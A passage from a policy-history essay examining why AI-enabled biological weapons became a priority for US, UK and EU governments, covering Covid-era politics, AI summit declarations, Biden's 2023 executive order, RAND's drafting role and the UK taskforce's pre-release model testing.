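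President Trump acted on that view on 5 May 2025, when he signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. The order, which does not mention AI, concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. Trump ended federal funding for this research in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a stricter policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

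One of its clauses nevertheless originated in AI policy. Trump told officials to revise the government's framework for screening DNA orders, a framework Biden had requested in the AI order that Trump later revoked. The safeguard thus moved from AI policy to laboratory policy when the presidency changed.

That September, Trump told the United Nations that "reckless experiments overseas" had caused the pandemic, and proposed an AI system to check whether states were obeying the Biological Weapons Convention. He was plainly worried about engineered viruses, but in this speech he presented AI as a way to reduce the danger.

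The American case supports part of the explanation, since the domestic politics of Covid clearly shaped what the government did about engineered pathogens. It also counts against the idea that fear of an engineered pandemic leads naturally to fear of AI. Trump's administration was more convinced than Biden's that Covid had come from a laboratory, yet on taking office it ended the reporting duty for biological models and cut the White House's biodefence staff. Biden's officials had put much less emphasis on the laboratory theory but had done more about AI. Trump's administration did keep testing models for biological risks, but it came to the subject later and by another route.

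### Europe's lesson about supplies

European officials remembered the pandemic as a time of shortages. In March 2020 several member states stopped exports of masks and other protective equipment, even to their neighbours. In early 2021 vaccines arrived late, and the European Commission sued AstraZeneca over its deliveries. The Commission concluded that Europe should buy jointly, stockpile more and know where its medicines came from. The results included HERA and a 2022 law that allows the Commission to recognise an EU-wide public health emergency.

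These measures would help in any outbreak, including a deliberate one, but they give officials no special reason to deal with AI developers. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when much of Europe was under Covid restrictions. The draft contained strict rules for AI in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but did not mention biological weapons. European officials already knew what a virus could do, but they had no reason to connect viruses with AI.

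### Whether to plan for disease and weapons together

Some specialists think the pandemic drew attention away from weapons. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, an essay for the security website War on the Rocks, Nabi (2026) criticises the American habit of planning for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks as one problem. The National Biodefense Strategy of October 2022 took this approach, as did the British strategy eight months later. Nabi accepts that the approach made sense while natural pathogens and weapons had similar biological limits. He argues that AI could remove those limits by letting an attacker design an agent to get past defences built for natural disease.

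The argument rests on three differences between natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks. Health agencies look for new variants of known viruses in samples from patients, whereas catching an attacker early means watching DNA orders and sales of laboratory equipment. Governments stockpile vaccines and drugs on the assumption that nobody has altered the pathogen to resist them. They also need to know who carried out an attack to deter the next one, while a natural outbreak has no culprit. Nabi fears that if officials treat outbreaks and attacks as a single subject, the money will go to hospitals and vaccines first, and work against attackers will get only the remainder.

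He goes too far in places. He writes as though AI systems could already produce expert weapons designs, although he also reports that current tools cannot create a pandemic virus from scratch. Britain's experience also suggests that joint planning need not neglect weapons. Its strategy led to a consortium of ten laboratories, under the defence laboratory at Porton Down, to distinguish natural outbreaks from accidents and attacks. British hospitals are also trying out tests that read all the genetic material in a sample, which might pick up an engineered virus that nobody was looking for. A programme for defence against weapons alone would have struggled to attract the money that Covid made available.

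Still, Nabi's point weakens the explanation from pandemic politics in one respect. Governments can spend heavily on the next pandemic without becoming more interested in misuse, so large post-Covid budgets do not show that Covid raised concern about AI. In King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides*, two health-security researchers make the related criticism that the British programme is weighted towards technocratic solutions, with too little study of how frightened or misinformed people behave. That preference is understandable given Britain's pride in its Covid vaccine.

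### A shock that everyone shared

Covid struck the US, UK and EU alike, so it can explain their different policies only through the different lessons each drew from it. Those lessons do account for some of the differences, particularly the form of Britain's taskforce and the change in American priorities in 2025. But a suitable lesson is easy to find once a government's actions are known. If the EU had acted first, someone would have cited its health emergency authority, HERA, and the memory of pandemic supply shortages. The explanation would be more convincing if drafts or minutes from 2023 showed officials citing Covid when they chose to put biology ahead of other dangers.

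The timing also limits how much Covid can explain. Worry about engineered pathogens predates the pandemic. The US government issued guidance for companies selling synthetic DNA in 2010, and paused funding for some risky virus experiments from 2014 to 2017. Britain's 2018 biological security strategy already listed deliberate attack, accidental release and research open to misuse among its main risks. The US, UK and EU did little about AI and biology for the first three years after the pandemic began, and they acted only after ChatGPT had appeared.

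Covid is most persuasive as an explanation of why biology became more prominent than nuclear weapons, even though the offices handling nuclear weapons were better equipped and the extinction statement listed nuclear war beside pandemics. Even this is uncertain, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had put nuclear war back in the news. But few living politicians had governed through a nuclear attack, whereas nearly all those in office in 2023 had lived through a pandemic, even in countries with no leading AI company or biodefence laboratory.

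## The explanation from summit diplomacy

According to the explanation from summit diplomacy, AI biological risk became prominent because of international summits. The host of a summit wants every government to accept a joint text, so officials look for a danger that rival governments can condemn together, and biological weapons suit this purpose better than most dangers. At a summit in November 2023, the United States, China and the EU declared special concern about the risks of AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines joined the declaration, although none of them had a leading AI company.

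### Why biology is easy to agree on

Michael Frank wrote in CSIS's commentary on the Bletchley summit that every country represented there belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, so he expected that governments could agree fairly easily on measures to stop people developing dangerous biological agents. This was a slight overstatement, because Israel attended and has never joined the convention. But no government at Bletchley openly defended having biological weapons.

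Governments find it harder to condemn cyberattacks together because they carry them out against each other. Frank noted that officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage against AI companies and about Chinese disinformation aimed at Americans. The discussion of cybersecurity at Bletchley seems to have been limited to attackers who don't work for a state. Discussing state attackers would have started a quarrel with China, whose attendance the British had worked hard to secure.

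The same reasoning might help explain why biology became more prominent than nuclear weapons. Five of the countries at Bletchley (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) openly have nuclear weapons and intend to keep them. They can all condemn nuclear terrorism, but not the weapons themselves.

Agreement on biology is limited, however. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added them. Since 2022 Russia has accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The United States denies this and accuses Russia of having an illegal weapons programme. Diplomats can avoid these disputes by talking only about terrorists and lone attackers, who take no part in the talks.

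That solution also works for other dangers. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that the leading AI powers could begin by cooperating against criminals who use AI for large-scale fraud or attacks on infrastructure. He reasoned that China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer systems to protect than any criminal group. If he is right, biological terrorism is only one example of a threat that governments easily agree on because the culprit is nobody's ally.

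### The Bletchley texts

British officials set the agenda before the summit. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focuses on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Its first example of misuse is a bad actor who gets help from AI with "biological or cyber-attacks". Officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums.

Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in bodies such as the G7. This focus also spared Britain an argument with China about disinformation, whether or not anyone intended that.

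On the summit's first day, a Canadian minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired a roundtable on misuse that covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. According to his summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the latest models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. At that time, nobody had published a large study of how much models helped such attackers. Britain released the summary as the summit's chair and not as its own policy, so the summary did not commit any government to that judgement.

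The wording that governments accepted was weaker. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU said they were "especially concerned" about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". This wording puts cybersecurity first and names biotechnology, an industry, rather than biological weapons. The same sentence says AI may amplify disinformation, and a UK government press release listed all three risks together.

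China and the United States also accepted the wording on cybersecurity and disinformation, which counts against the argument that biology was uniquely easy to agree on. Both could accept it because the sentence accused nobody and required nothing specific, and almost any danger can go into a declaration when the wording is that vague.

### The G7's list

According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, G7 leaders had already adopted a more explicit text on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. This voluntary code for AI developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists seven kinds of risk to test for. CBRN risks come first, offensive cyber capabilities second and disinformation sixth.

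The G7 code's list of risks came largely from the commitments that companies made to the White House in July. The companies had promised to look at how AI could "lower barriers to entry" for developing weapons, and the G7 used the same phrase. Both lists then covered cyber capabilities, the use of tools, models that copy themselves, and bias, in that order, and both noted that cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence. The G7 added nuclear weapons, non-state actors and threats to democratic values. Inflection AI had signed the July commitments, and its statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* also describes the code as building on them.

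The copied wording is strong evidence that the G7 took up an American list, but the explanation from summit diplomacy predicts the opposite order. The G7 may still have helped pass the list on. The EU takes part in the G7, so European officials had a list with CBRN at the top long before they drafted their Code of Practice.

### Seoul

Governments named biological weapons most clearly at the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that doesn't mention weapons. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed that an AI model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

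The ministers cited the biological and chemical weapons conventions and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. This is good evidence for part of the mechanism, because the ministers could build on promises that most of their governments had already made. They had no comparable treaty to cite on loss of control, but they still gave it its own paragraph, where they also asked for more data on systems that act with little supervision.

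They also hoped to have proposals on the thresholds at which risks become severe ready before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* used biological and chemical weapons as the main example of this work. China sent representatives to the ministers' meeting, but MLex (2024) reported that it did not join the agreements.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai, made separate commitments in Seoul, which are reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or release a model at all.

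The Seoul summit commitments do not mention biology. The 16 companies could choose which severe risks to measure, although their thresholds were supposed to align with international agreements their home governments had joined, which in every case include the Biological Weapons Convention. Anthropic and OpenAI had already put biology into their own frameworks in 2023, so the summit gave other companies a deadline and a format but did not introduce the subject.

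### A report that governments did not have to endorse

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, came out shortly before the Paris summit.

The report is partly a diplomatic document. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel, which included American and Chinese experts. The writers included Deborah Raji, who had criticised the influence of Open Philanthropy's network in Washington, and the outside reviewers included RAND, CLTR and Anthropic. People who disagreed about which dangers mattered most could all contribute because the report summarises evidence without recommending policies.

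Britain supplied part of the report's secretariat, from inside AISI, and owns the copyright. Bengio wrote that the British government had accepted the scientists' complete independence. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government could therefore help produce a chapter on biological attacks without having to say whether it agreed.

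The 2025 edition lists biological and chemical attacks last of the four malicious uses, after fake content, manipulation of public opinion and cyberattacks. The order is probably not a ranking, but nothing suggests that the panel gave biology special treatment to please the governments involved. The report's main diplomatic effect may have been to keep the subject in an international document after ministers stopped mentioning it in their own.

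### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the next summit in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and put more emphasis on investment and innovation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations held sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and attendees discussed Bengio's report in a back room.

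The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a copy of the joint statement from three days before the summit. It mainly covers access to AI, jobs, energy and the public interest. Governments promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", but did not mention biological weapons or the thresholds ministers had hoped for in Seoul.

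The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British government complained that the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Three days after the summit ended, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute and gave chemical and biological weapons as the first example of the risks it would study.

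India hosted the February 2026 summit, invited a wider range of participants and made development the theme. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the final declaration, including the United States and China. A few more joined later. In the Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the participants noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" but did not name any weapon.

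Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) described the declaration as cautious about risks that included "devastating new pathogens", but pathogens don't appear in the official text. The same article quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had said the day before that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The declaration was mild enough that the United States still signed it.

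Biological risk therefore lost ground in the official texts when the hosts changed the theme. The table compares the main texts that governments agreed.

| Text | Governments | China included? | Wording on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 | No | CBRN, first of seven risks |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | "Biotechnology", after cybersecurity |
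| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Chemical or biological weapons |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60, without the US and UK | Yes | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80, including the US and UK | Yes | None |

If biology is the danger on which rivals most easily agree, it should be the one most likely to stay in a text when agreement is difficult. Of these five texts, biological or CBRN weapons are named only in those that China did not sign. The texts it did sign refer to the danger more vaguely or not at all. Five texts are too few to prove much, and China may have stayed out of the Seoul statement because of the plans for thresholds and testing rather than the mention of weapons. The Seoul signatories also included India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, so the wording was acceptable well beyond America's allies.

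A defender of this explanation can reply that France and India didn't want a safety summit, so they didn't need a risk that was easy to agree on for the text. This is reasonable, but it implies that the host's priorities mattered more than what the guests could agree on. It also doesn't explain why Britain, the first host, wanted to talk about weapons and loss of control.

### The American head start

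The Bletchley summit cannot have started American concern about AI and biology, because the companies made their July commitments more than three months before it and Biden issued his executive order two days before it. The approaching summit may have encouraged his officials to finish the order in time, but that would explain only when the order was issued and not what it contained.

Vice President Kamala Harris set out the American position in a speech at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit. She named cyberattacks and AI-made bioweapons as dangers to millions of people, then asked for equal attention to the harms that AI was already causing. Her example, which Frank quotes, was an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and she asked whether that was not "existential for him".

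Harris was expressing a disagreement between the US and UK governments. Sunak had warned of an unlikely but extreme case in which humanity lost control of AI, while the White House emphasised bias, jobs and national security. According to ITPro Today, her office also helped get civil society invited, and Raji was among those expected to attend. The article presents the biological measures in Biden's order as something the two governments agreed on.

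This suggests a more modest version of the argument that biology is easy to agree on. Biology may have helped allies manage a disagreement more than it helped bring Washington and Beijing together. A biological attack was catastrophic enough to concern people who feared human extinction. People who disliked speculation about runaway machines could also take it seriously, because it involved a familiar crime and an identifiable culprit.

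The summits were also not needed to keep biological risk on the policy agenda. In 2025, after governments had left biology out of the Paris statement, the Trump administration's AI plan retained testing for biological risk, and the EU put CBRN first in its Code of Practice.

### Deadlines, institutes and prestige

The summits had clearer effects on timing and institutions. Before Bletchley, British officials published an overview of safety practices and encouraged companies to respond with their own policies. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, lists seven that responded, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that refused would have had to explain why at the summit, in front of its rivals and 28 governments. The deadline was loose, since OpenAI did not publish its full Preparedness Framework until December.

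The meeting also spread methods and vocabulary. The Frontier AI Taskforce gave demonstrations to officials from countries that could not test the models on their own, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at about the same time. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with such an institute or something similar by the following autumn. They found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all "heavily influenced" by the process that led to Bletchley. All three concentrated on testing models, and such tests cover risks including cyber, chemical and biological misuse.

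Araujo and colleagues were not trying to explain why governments created the institutes, so the influence they describe is only moderate evidence about causes. The American institute could have tested for biological risks even without the Bletchley summit, given what companies had already promised the White House. Japan is a more likely case of influence, though it had also led the Hiroshima process.

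Britain gained prestige from the summit. Ministers, assessing their own event, told Parliament that it had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". Critics quoted by ITPro Today thought that Sunak was courting technology companies and seeking influence after Brexit. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it".

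Britain's desire for prestige could explain why it took up risks that no other forum was handling, but the risk of losing control of AI would have served that purpose as well as biology did. The Frontier AI Taskforce first warned publicly about biosecurity in September 2023, three months after Sunak had announced the summit, so the guest list could have influenced the choice of biology. Proving this would require drafts or minutes showing that British officials chose biology because they expected China and the other guests to accept it.

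## Washington and London in 2023

Few drafts or minutes from 2023 are public. But the published texts are dated, some share wording, and several participants later talked to reporters. This is enough evidence to partly reconstruct who influenced whom in the US and UK governments, the first two to act.

### From testimony to the July commitments

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, appeared before three congressional committees between February and April 2023. On 28 February, he presented synthetic biology and AI as separate threats, associating new viruses with the first and cyber weapons and disinformation with the second (Matheny 2023, *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*). Eight days later, he listed "the design of advanced biological weapons" among the dangers of AI itself (Matheny 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness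 Posed by AI*). On 19 April, he told a third committee that new cyber weapons and bioweapons developed with AI kept him up at night (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

He may have tailored his remarks to each committee, since eight days is a short time to change one's mind. Either way, a former White House official told senators about AI and biological weapons before OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, so the idea need not have reached Washington through the labs.

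Matheny's worry differed somewhat from the labs'. He asked for more spending on biodefence because AI might help to design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature", a danger Sandbrink associated with design tools. Anthropic and OpenAI had mainly tested whether a chatbot could help people do what experts can already do.

President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet for the July commitments, says the companies then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity. If the labs were pressing the White House about biology at that point, they did so through other channels, such as the briefing Rocco Casagrande gave there in the spring.

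By 21 July biology had become a leading concern. Seven companies made eight promises, the first of which was to test their models for "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", as quoted by WilmerHale. Independent experts would do some of the testing, but the companies did not promise to withhold a model that did badly.

The longer list of dangers in the commitments covers weapons, cyberattack, a model's use of tools and its ability to copy itself. A biodefence official would have had little reason to think of self-copying, but ARC Evals, a non-profit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for it before release, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Outside experts had also tested the two companies' models for help with biological weapons. The dangers on the list therefore seem to be those that the leading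 labs and the researchers around them were already testing for. This is the best evidence that the labs influenced the choice of biology in Washington, although it does not show whether a company or an official wrote the list.

Dario Amodei's Senate testimony came four days after the commitments, so if Anthropic's findings influenced them, they must have reached officials privately.

### What the executive order required

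The White House announced in its July fact sheet that it was already working on an executive order, which Biden signed on 30 October. The order's section on weapons covers all CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The biological provisions fall into three groups.

The first is a duty to report, which the White House imposed under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of the most capable general models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights and how the models did in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses.

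Another clause covers computing clusters that can perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 11.5 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

The second group concerns companies that make DNA to order. These companies can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" them to do so. Within another 180 days, agencies that fund life-science research were to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy only from companies that followed the framework. Homeland Security would then develop ways to test whether the screening worked. Biden could not compel the companies to screen without a new law, but he could steer a large part of their business to those that did.

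The remaining provisions required Homeland Security to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tests for dangerous outputs, including biological ones. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study's subjects included the pathogen data that the government owns or pays for, and models trained on biological data.

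### Where the provisions came from

The order's clause on reporting test results is the easiest to trace to the July commitments. Until the government published its own guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools and self-replication. These are the first four dangers on the July list, in the same sequence. Four items can be arranged in 24 ways, so the matching sequence is unlikely to be a coincidence, even if the drafters had chosen the same four independently. The drafters made one notable change, keeping only the biological risks where the July commitments had also mentioned chemical and radiological ones.

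DNA screening has a longer history. The federal government had issued guidance for DNA companies in 2010. Seven months before ChatGPT's release, EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from a consortium of engineering biologists, recommended how to update that guidance. Biden's officials wrote that their framework should incorporate existing government guidance "as appropriate", and justified the framework by saying that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse. People who had wanted stricter screening for years could now cite AI as a reason for it and use a presidential order to introduce it.

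This history fits the readiness explanation well, but it doesn't rule out the network explanation. Civil servants, DNA companies and foundation-funded scientists had all worked on the problem. Good Ventures lists an $890,000 grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended, for research on screening methods at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three other institutions.

The agencies' tasks mostly follow their existing responsibilities. Homeland Security already had an office for weapons of mass destruction, and the Energy Department had the laboratories. The White House also had the National Academies' study and the yearly findings on DNA screening sent to its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which was created after Covid. This slightly supports the pandemic politics explanation, though it shows who received the reports, not why officials wanted them.

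It is unclear who proposed the lower threshold for biological models. The threshold fits poorly with the rest of the order, which defines the models of main concern as those trained on broad data and with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences would often meet neither condition. Someone who was probably thinking about design tools, as Sandbrink and Matheny were, seems to have added the biological threshold to a scheme designed for chatbots. The labs had no obvious reason to suggest it, since the duty would fall mainly on universities and specialised firms that had not taken part in the July commitments.

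### RAND and the drafting

RAND's part in the order is better documented than any other outside body's, though the documentation is mostly second-hand. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order. He relied on a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains all the biological provisions. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

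A week before Biden signed the order, Matheny told his staff that RAND's analyses had "informed" it. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* reports that RAND later said Matheny had "no role" in crafting it. Both statements can be true if his colleagues did the writing. Cruz's summary of the Politico report mentions a senior information scientist, which was Jeff Alstott's title at RAND.

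Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" recommendations that Alstott made to the Senate on 19 September. Readers can check this claim against the text. The left-hand column lists the proposals from *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023).

| RAND's proposal, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners report them. Officials draft rules for cloud companies with foreign customers |
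| Developers of models above 10^26 operations follow set security procedures | Developers report what security they have |
| Independent assessors review such models before, during and after training, and the government can hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their own tests |
| Companies and agencies can share safety problems in a legal safe harbour | No general equivalent |
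| DNA companies and makers of DNA-printing machines must check their customers | The government encourages checks and attaches conditions to research money |
| Companies must screen any DNA above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | The government encourages screening and sets no length |

Cruz exaggerated. The order covers most of the subjects on RAND's list but is weaker on almost all of them, and it omits independent assessment, the item closest to a licence. Officials seem to have taken RAND's options and kept those a president could carry out without Congress.

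The figure of 10^26 is the closest match between Alstott's testimony and the order, but it does not prove copying. Alstott described it as several times larger than any existing system, and any official who wanted a round number just above the models of the day would probably have chosen it too. It is also uncertain which text came first. Officials had been working on the order for at least two months when Alstott testified, and if RAND was sending them drafts, he may have been telling the Senate what a draft already contained.

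Even if Politico's account is right, RAND's drafting cannot explain why biology was a priority, because biosecurity already came first in the fact sheet that announced the order. RAND more plausibly affected what the government would do about biology, by supplying wording when officials needed it quickly. It could have affected the decision to prioritize biology only at an earlier stage, through Matheny's testimony or through private conversations, of which there is no public record.

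Alstott's testimony for the think tank also went further than the evidence. He told senators that existing models could assist with "the conception, design, and implementation" of biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Two months earlier, Amodei, whose company had commissioned tests, had told them that the help models could give was incomplete and unreliable.

### Downing Street and access to the models

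In London, biology appears later in the record. Ministers put £100 million into the AI taskforce in April 2023, partly for economic reasons, and named the Vaccine Taskforce as their model. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", but does not mention biology.

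TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, from two people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to discuss risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit and got each of them to agree that the taskforce could test new models before release.

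The declaration sounds like the Center for AI Safety's statement, which came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, because the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing it, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. Either way, their account counts against the idea that the labs came to Downing Street to lobby about danger, because in it Sunak raised the subject, though he was apparently reacting to something the chief executives had signed.

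Sunak announced the summit in early June and the access agreement on 12 June. That day, another part of his government published the new Biological Security Strategy, which had a single sentence on the dangers of combining biology with AI and robotics. The people negotiating with the AI companies and the people planning for biological threats were evidently not yet working on the same problem. If biodefence officials had persuaded Sunak to seek access to the models, they would hardly have left the subject out of their own strategy.

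The companies had promised "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what that meant. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the model weights. The companies refused because other governments would want the same and the weights were their most valuable property. Officials found that they could run most of the tests they had in mind through an ordinary chat window. They dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake.

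The government testers then worried that the companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass them. The labs agreed to keep no logs of the tests. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models and to ask about harmless stand-ins for dangerous viruses. This limited their use of secret knowledge about real weapons, which is supposed to be one of a government tester's advantages over a company. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, thought the stand-ins would reveal the same abilities.

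The agreement was voluntary, so officials had a reason to stay on good terms with the firms they were testing. It also put Britain ahead of the United States. According to TIME, the US institute signed early-access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic only in August 2024, fourteen months after Sunak's announcement.

### When the taskforce took up biology

The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, from early September 2023, already contains the warning about biosecurity, directly after a similar sentence about software and cyberattacks. A less prominent announcement between April and August might contain an earlier mention.

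British officials had seen the American list, which made biology a priority, at least six weeks before the taskforce's report. The July fact sheet names Britain among 20 governments that the White House had consulted about the commitments. This doesn't prove that the British copied the Americans, because British officials were also talking to the labs directly. But no published British text about the taskforce suggests an earlier, independent decision to concentrate on biology.

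The taskforce's choice of partners supports the same conclusion. In its September report, the taskforce announced that it would work with Alstott and Christopher Mouton of RAND. Mouton was then leading RAND's research on whether chatbots could help someone plan a biological attack. None of the other partners named in the report specialised in biology. One doctor sat on the advisory board, but the taskforce had appointed her to advise on medical uses of AI.

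The taskforce's second progress report, from 30 October, adds Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had tested Claude for Anthropic. The most prominent recruit in the report was Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of advanced AI. She later became AISI's chief technology officer.

The British government got much of its first expertise on AI and biology from two American organisations that had both already been advising people in Washington. Their advice may have been excellent. But the two governments had consulted some of the same people, so their agreement in the autumn of 2023 about the danger was not independent.

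On 26 October Sunak announced that the taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. The summit was a week away and had shaped the taskforce's programme for months. In its September report, the taskforce described its work with ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety as preparation for the summit. In its October report, it promised ten-minute demonstrations there on misuse (which included biology), societal harm, loss of control and unpredictable progress. The summit gave the taskforce a deadline and an audience, but there is no sign that it was the reason the taskforce worked on biology.

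### The same people in several accounts

Matheny's career shows why credit is hard to assign in Washington. He directed IARPA, which funds advanced research for American intelligence, and then founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money. From March 2021 to June 2022 he worked in the White House on technology and national security. He took over RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny*, a profile on the OECD's website. According to Cruz's letter, he also sat on the board of the Horizon Institute and was one of five members of the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. Anthropic announced the trust on 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified and about six weeks before Biden signed the order.

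Matheny's warning to senators in March 2023 could count as evidence for almost any of the explanations, so it does little to favour one over another, however influential it was. He was a former intelligence official drawing on what he had learned in government, as the readiness explanation predicts. He was also the head of a body that Open Philanthropy was about to fund, and by the autumn he had a formal role at a frontier lab.

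Alstott had followed much the same path. He managed a portfolio at IARPA that included both AI and biosecurity, then worked for the White House science office and the National Security Council before moving to RAND. If Politico is right that RAND sent drafts to the White House, a recent White House staff member was sending text to his former colleagues, which neither "lobbying" nor "independent advice" describes well.

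The pattern extends to Ben Buchanan, one of Biden's AI advisers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, from released government records, that Matheny recruited him to the White House from CSET. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so in this case no foundation was paying for an official. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The article counts restrictions on computer chip exports to China among his main White House achievements and does not connect him with the biological provisions.

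In London, Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. He had run a research team at OpenAI before co-founding the Alignment Research Centre. ARC Evals, which was part of the centre, was one of the taskforce's partners. His appointment could be evidence of the labs' influence or of the network's.

Merging the network and the labs into a single account of a small expert community would be accurate for much of 2023, but it would hide the fact that the companies had models to test and products to sell, while RAND had neither. Where the companies and RAND wanted different things, the order sometimes shows whose preference prevailed. Its leniency on assessment suited the companies better than it suited RAND, although Anthropic had asked for compulsory tests. Its biological threshold was closer to the concerns of biosecurity specialists than to anything the companies had asked for.

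The most useful documents for distinguishing the explanations further would be a dated draft containing the 10^23 figure, or the first version of the July list with its author's name. Interviews with career biodefence staff who had never worked for a lab or a foundation-funded body would also help. If those staff had been warning about chatbots before the spring of 2023, the readiness explanation would be much stronger than it now looks.

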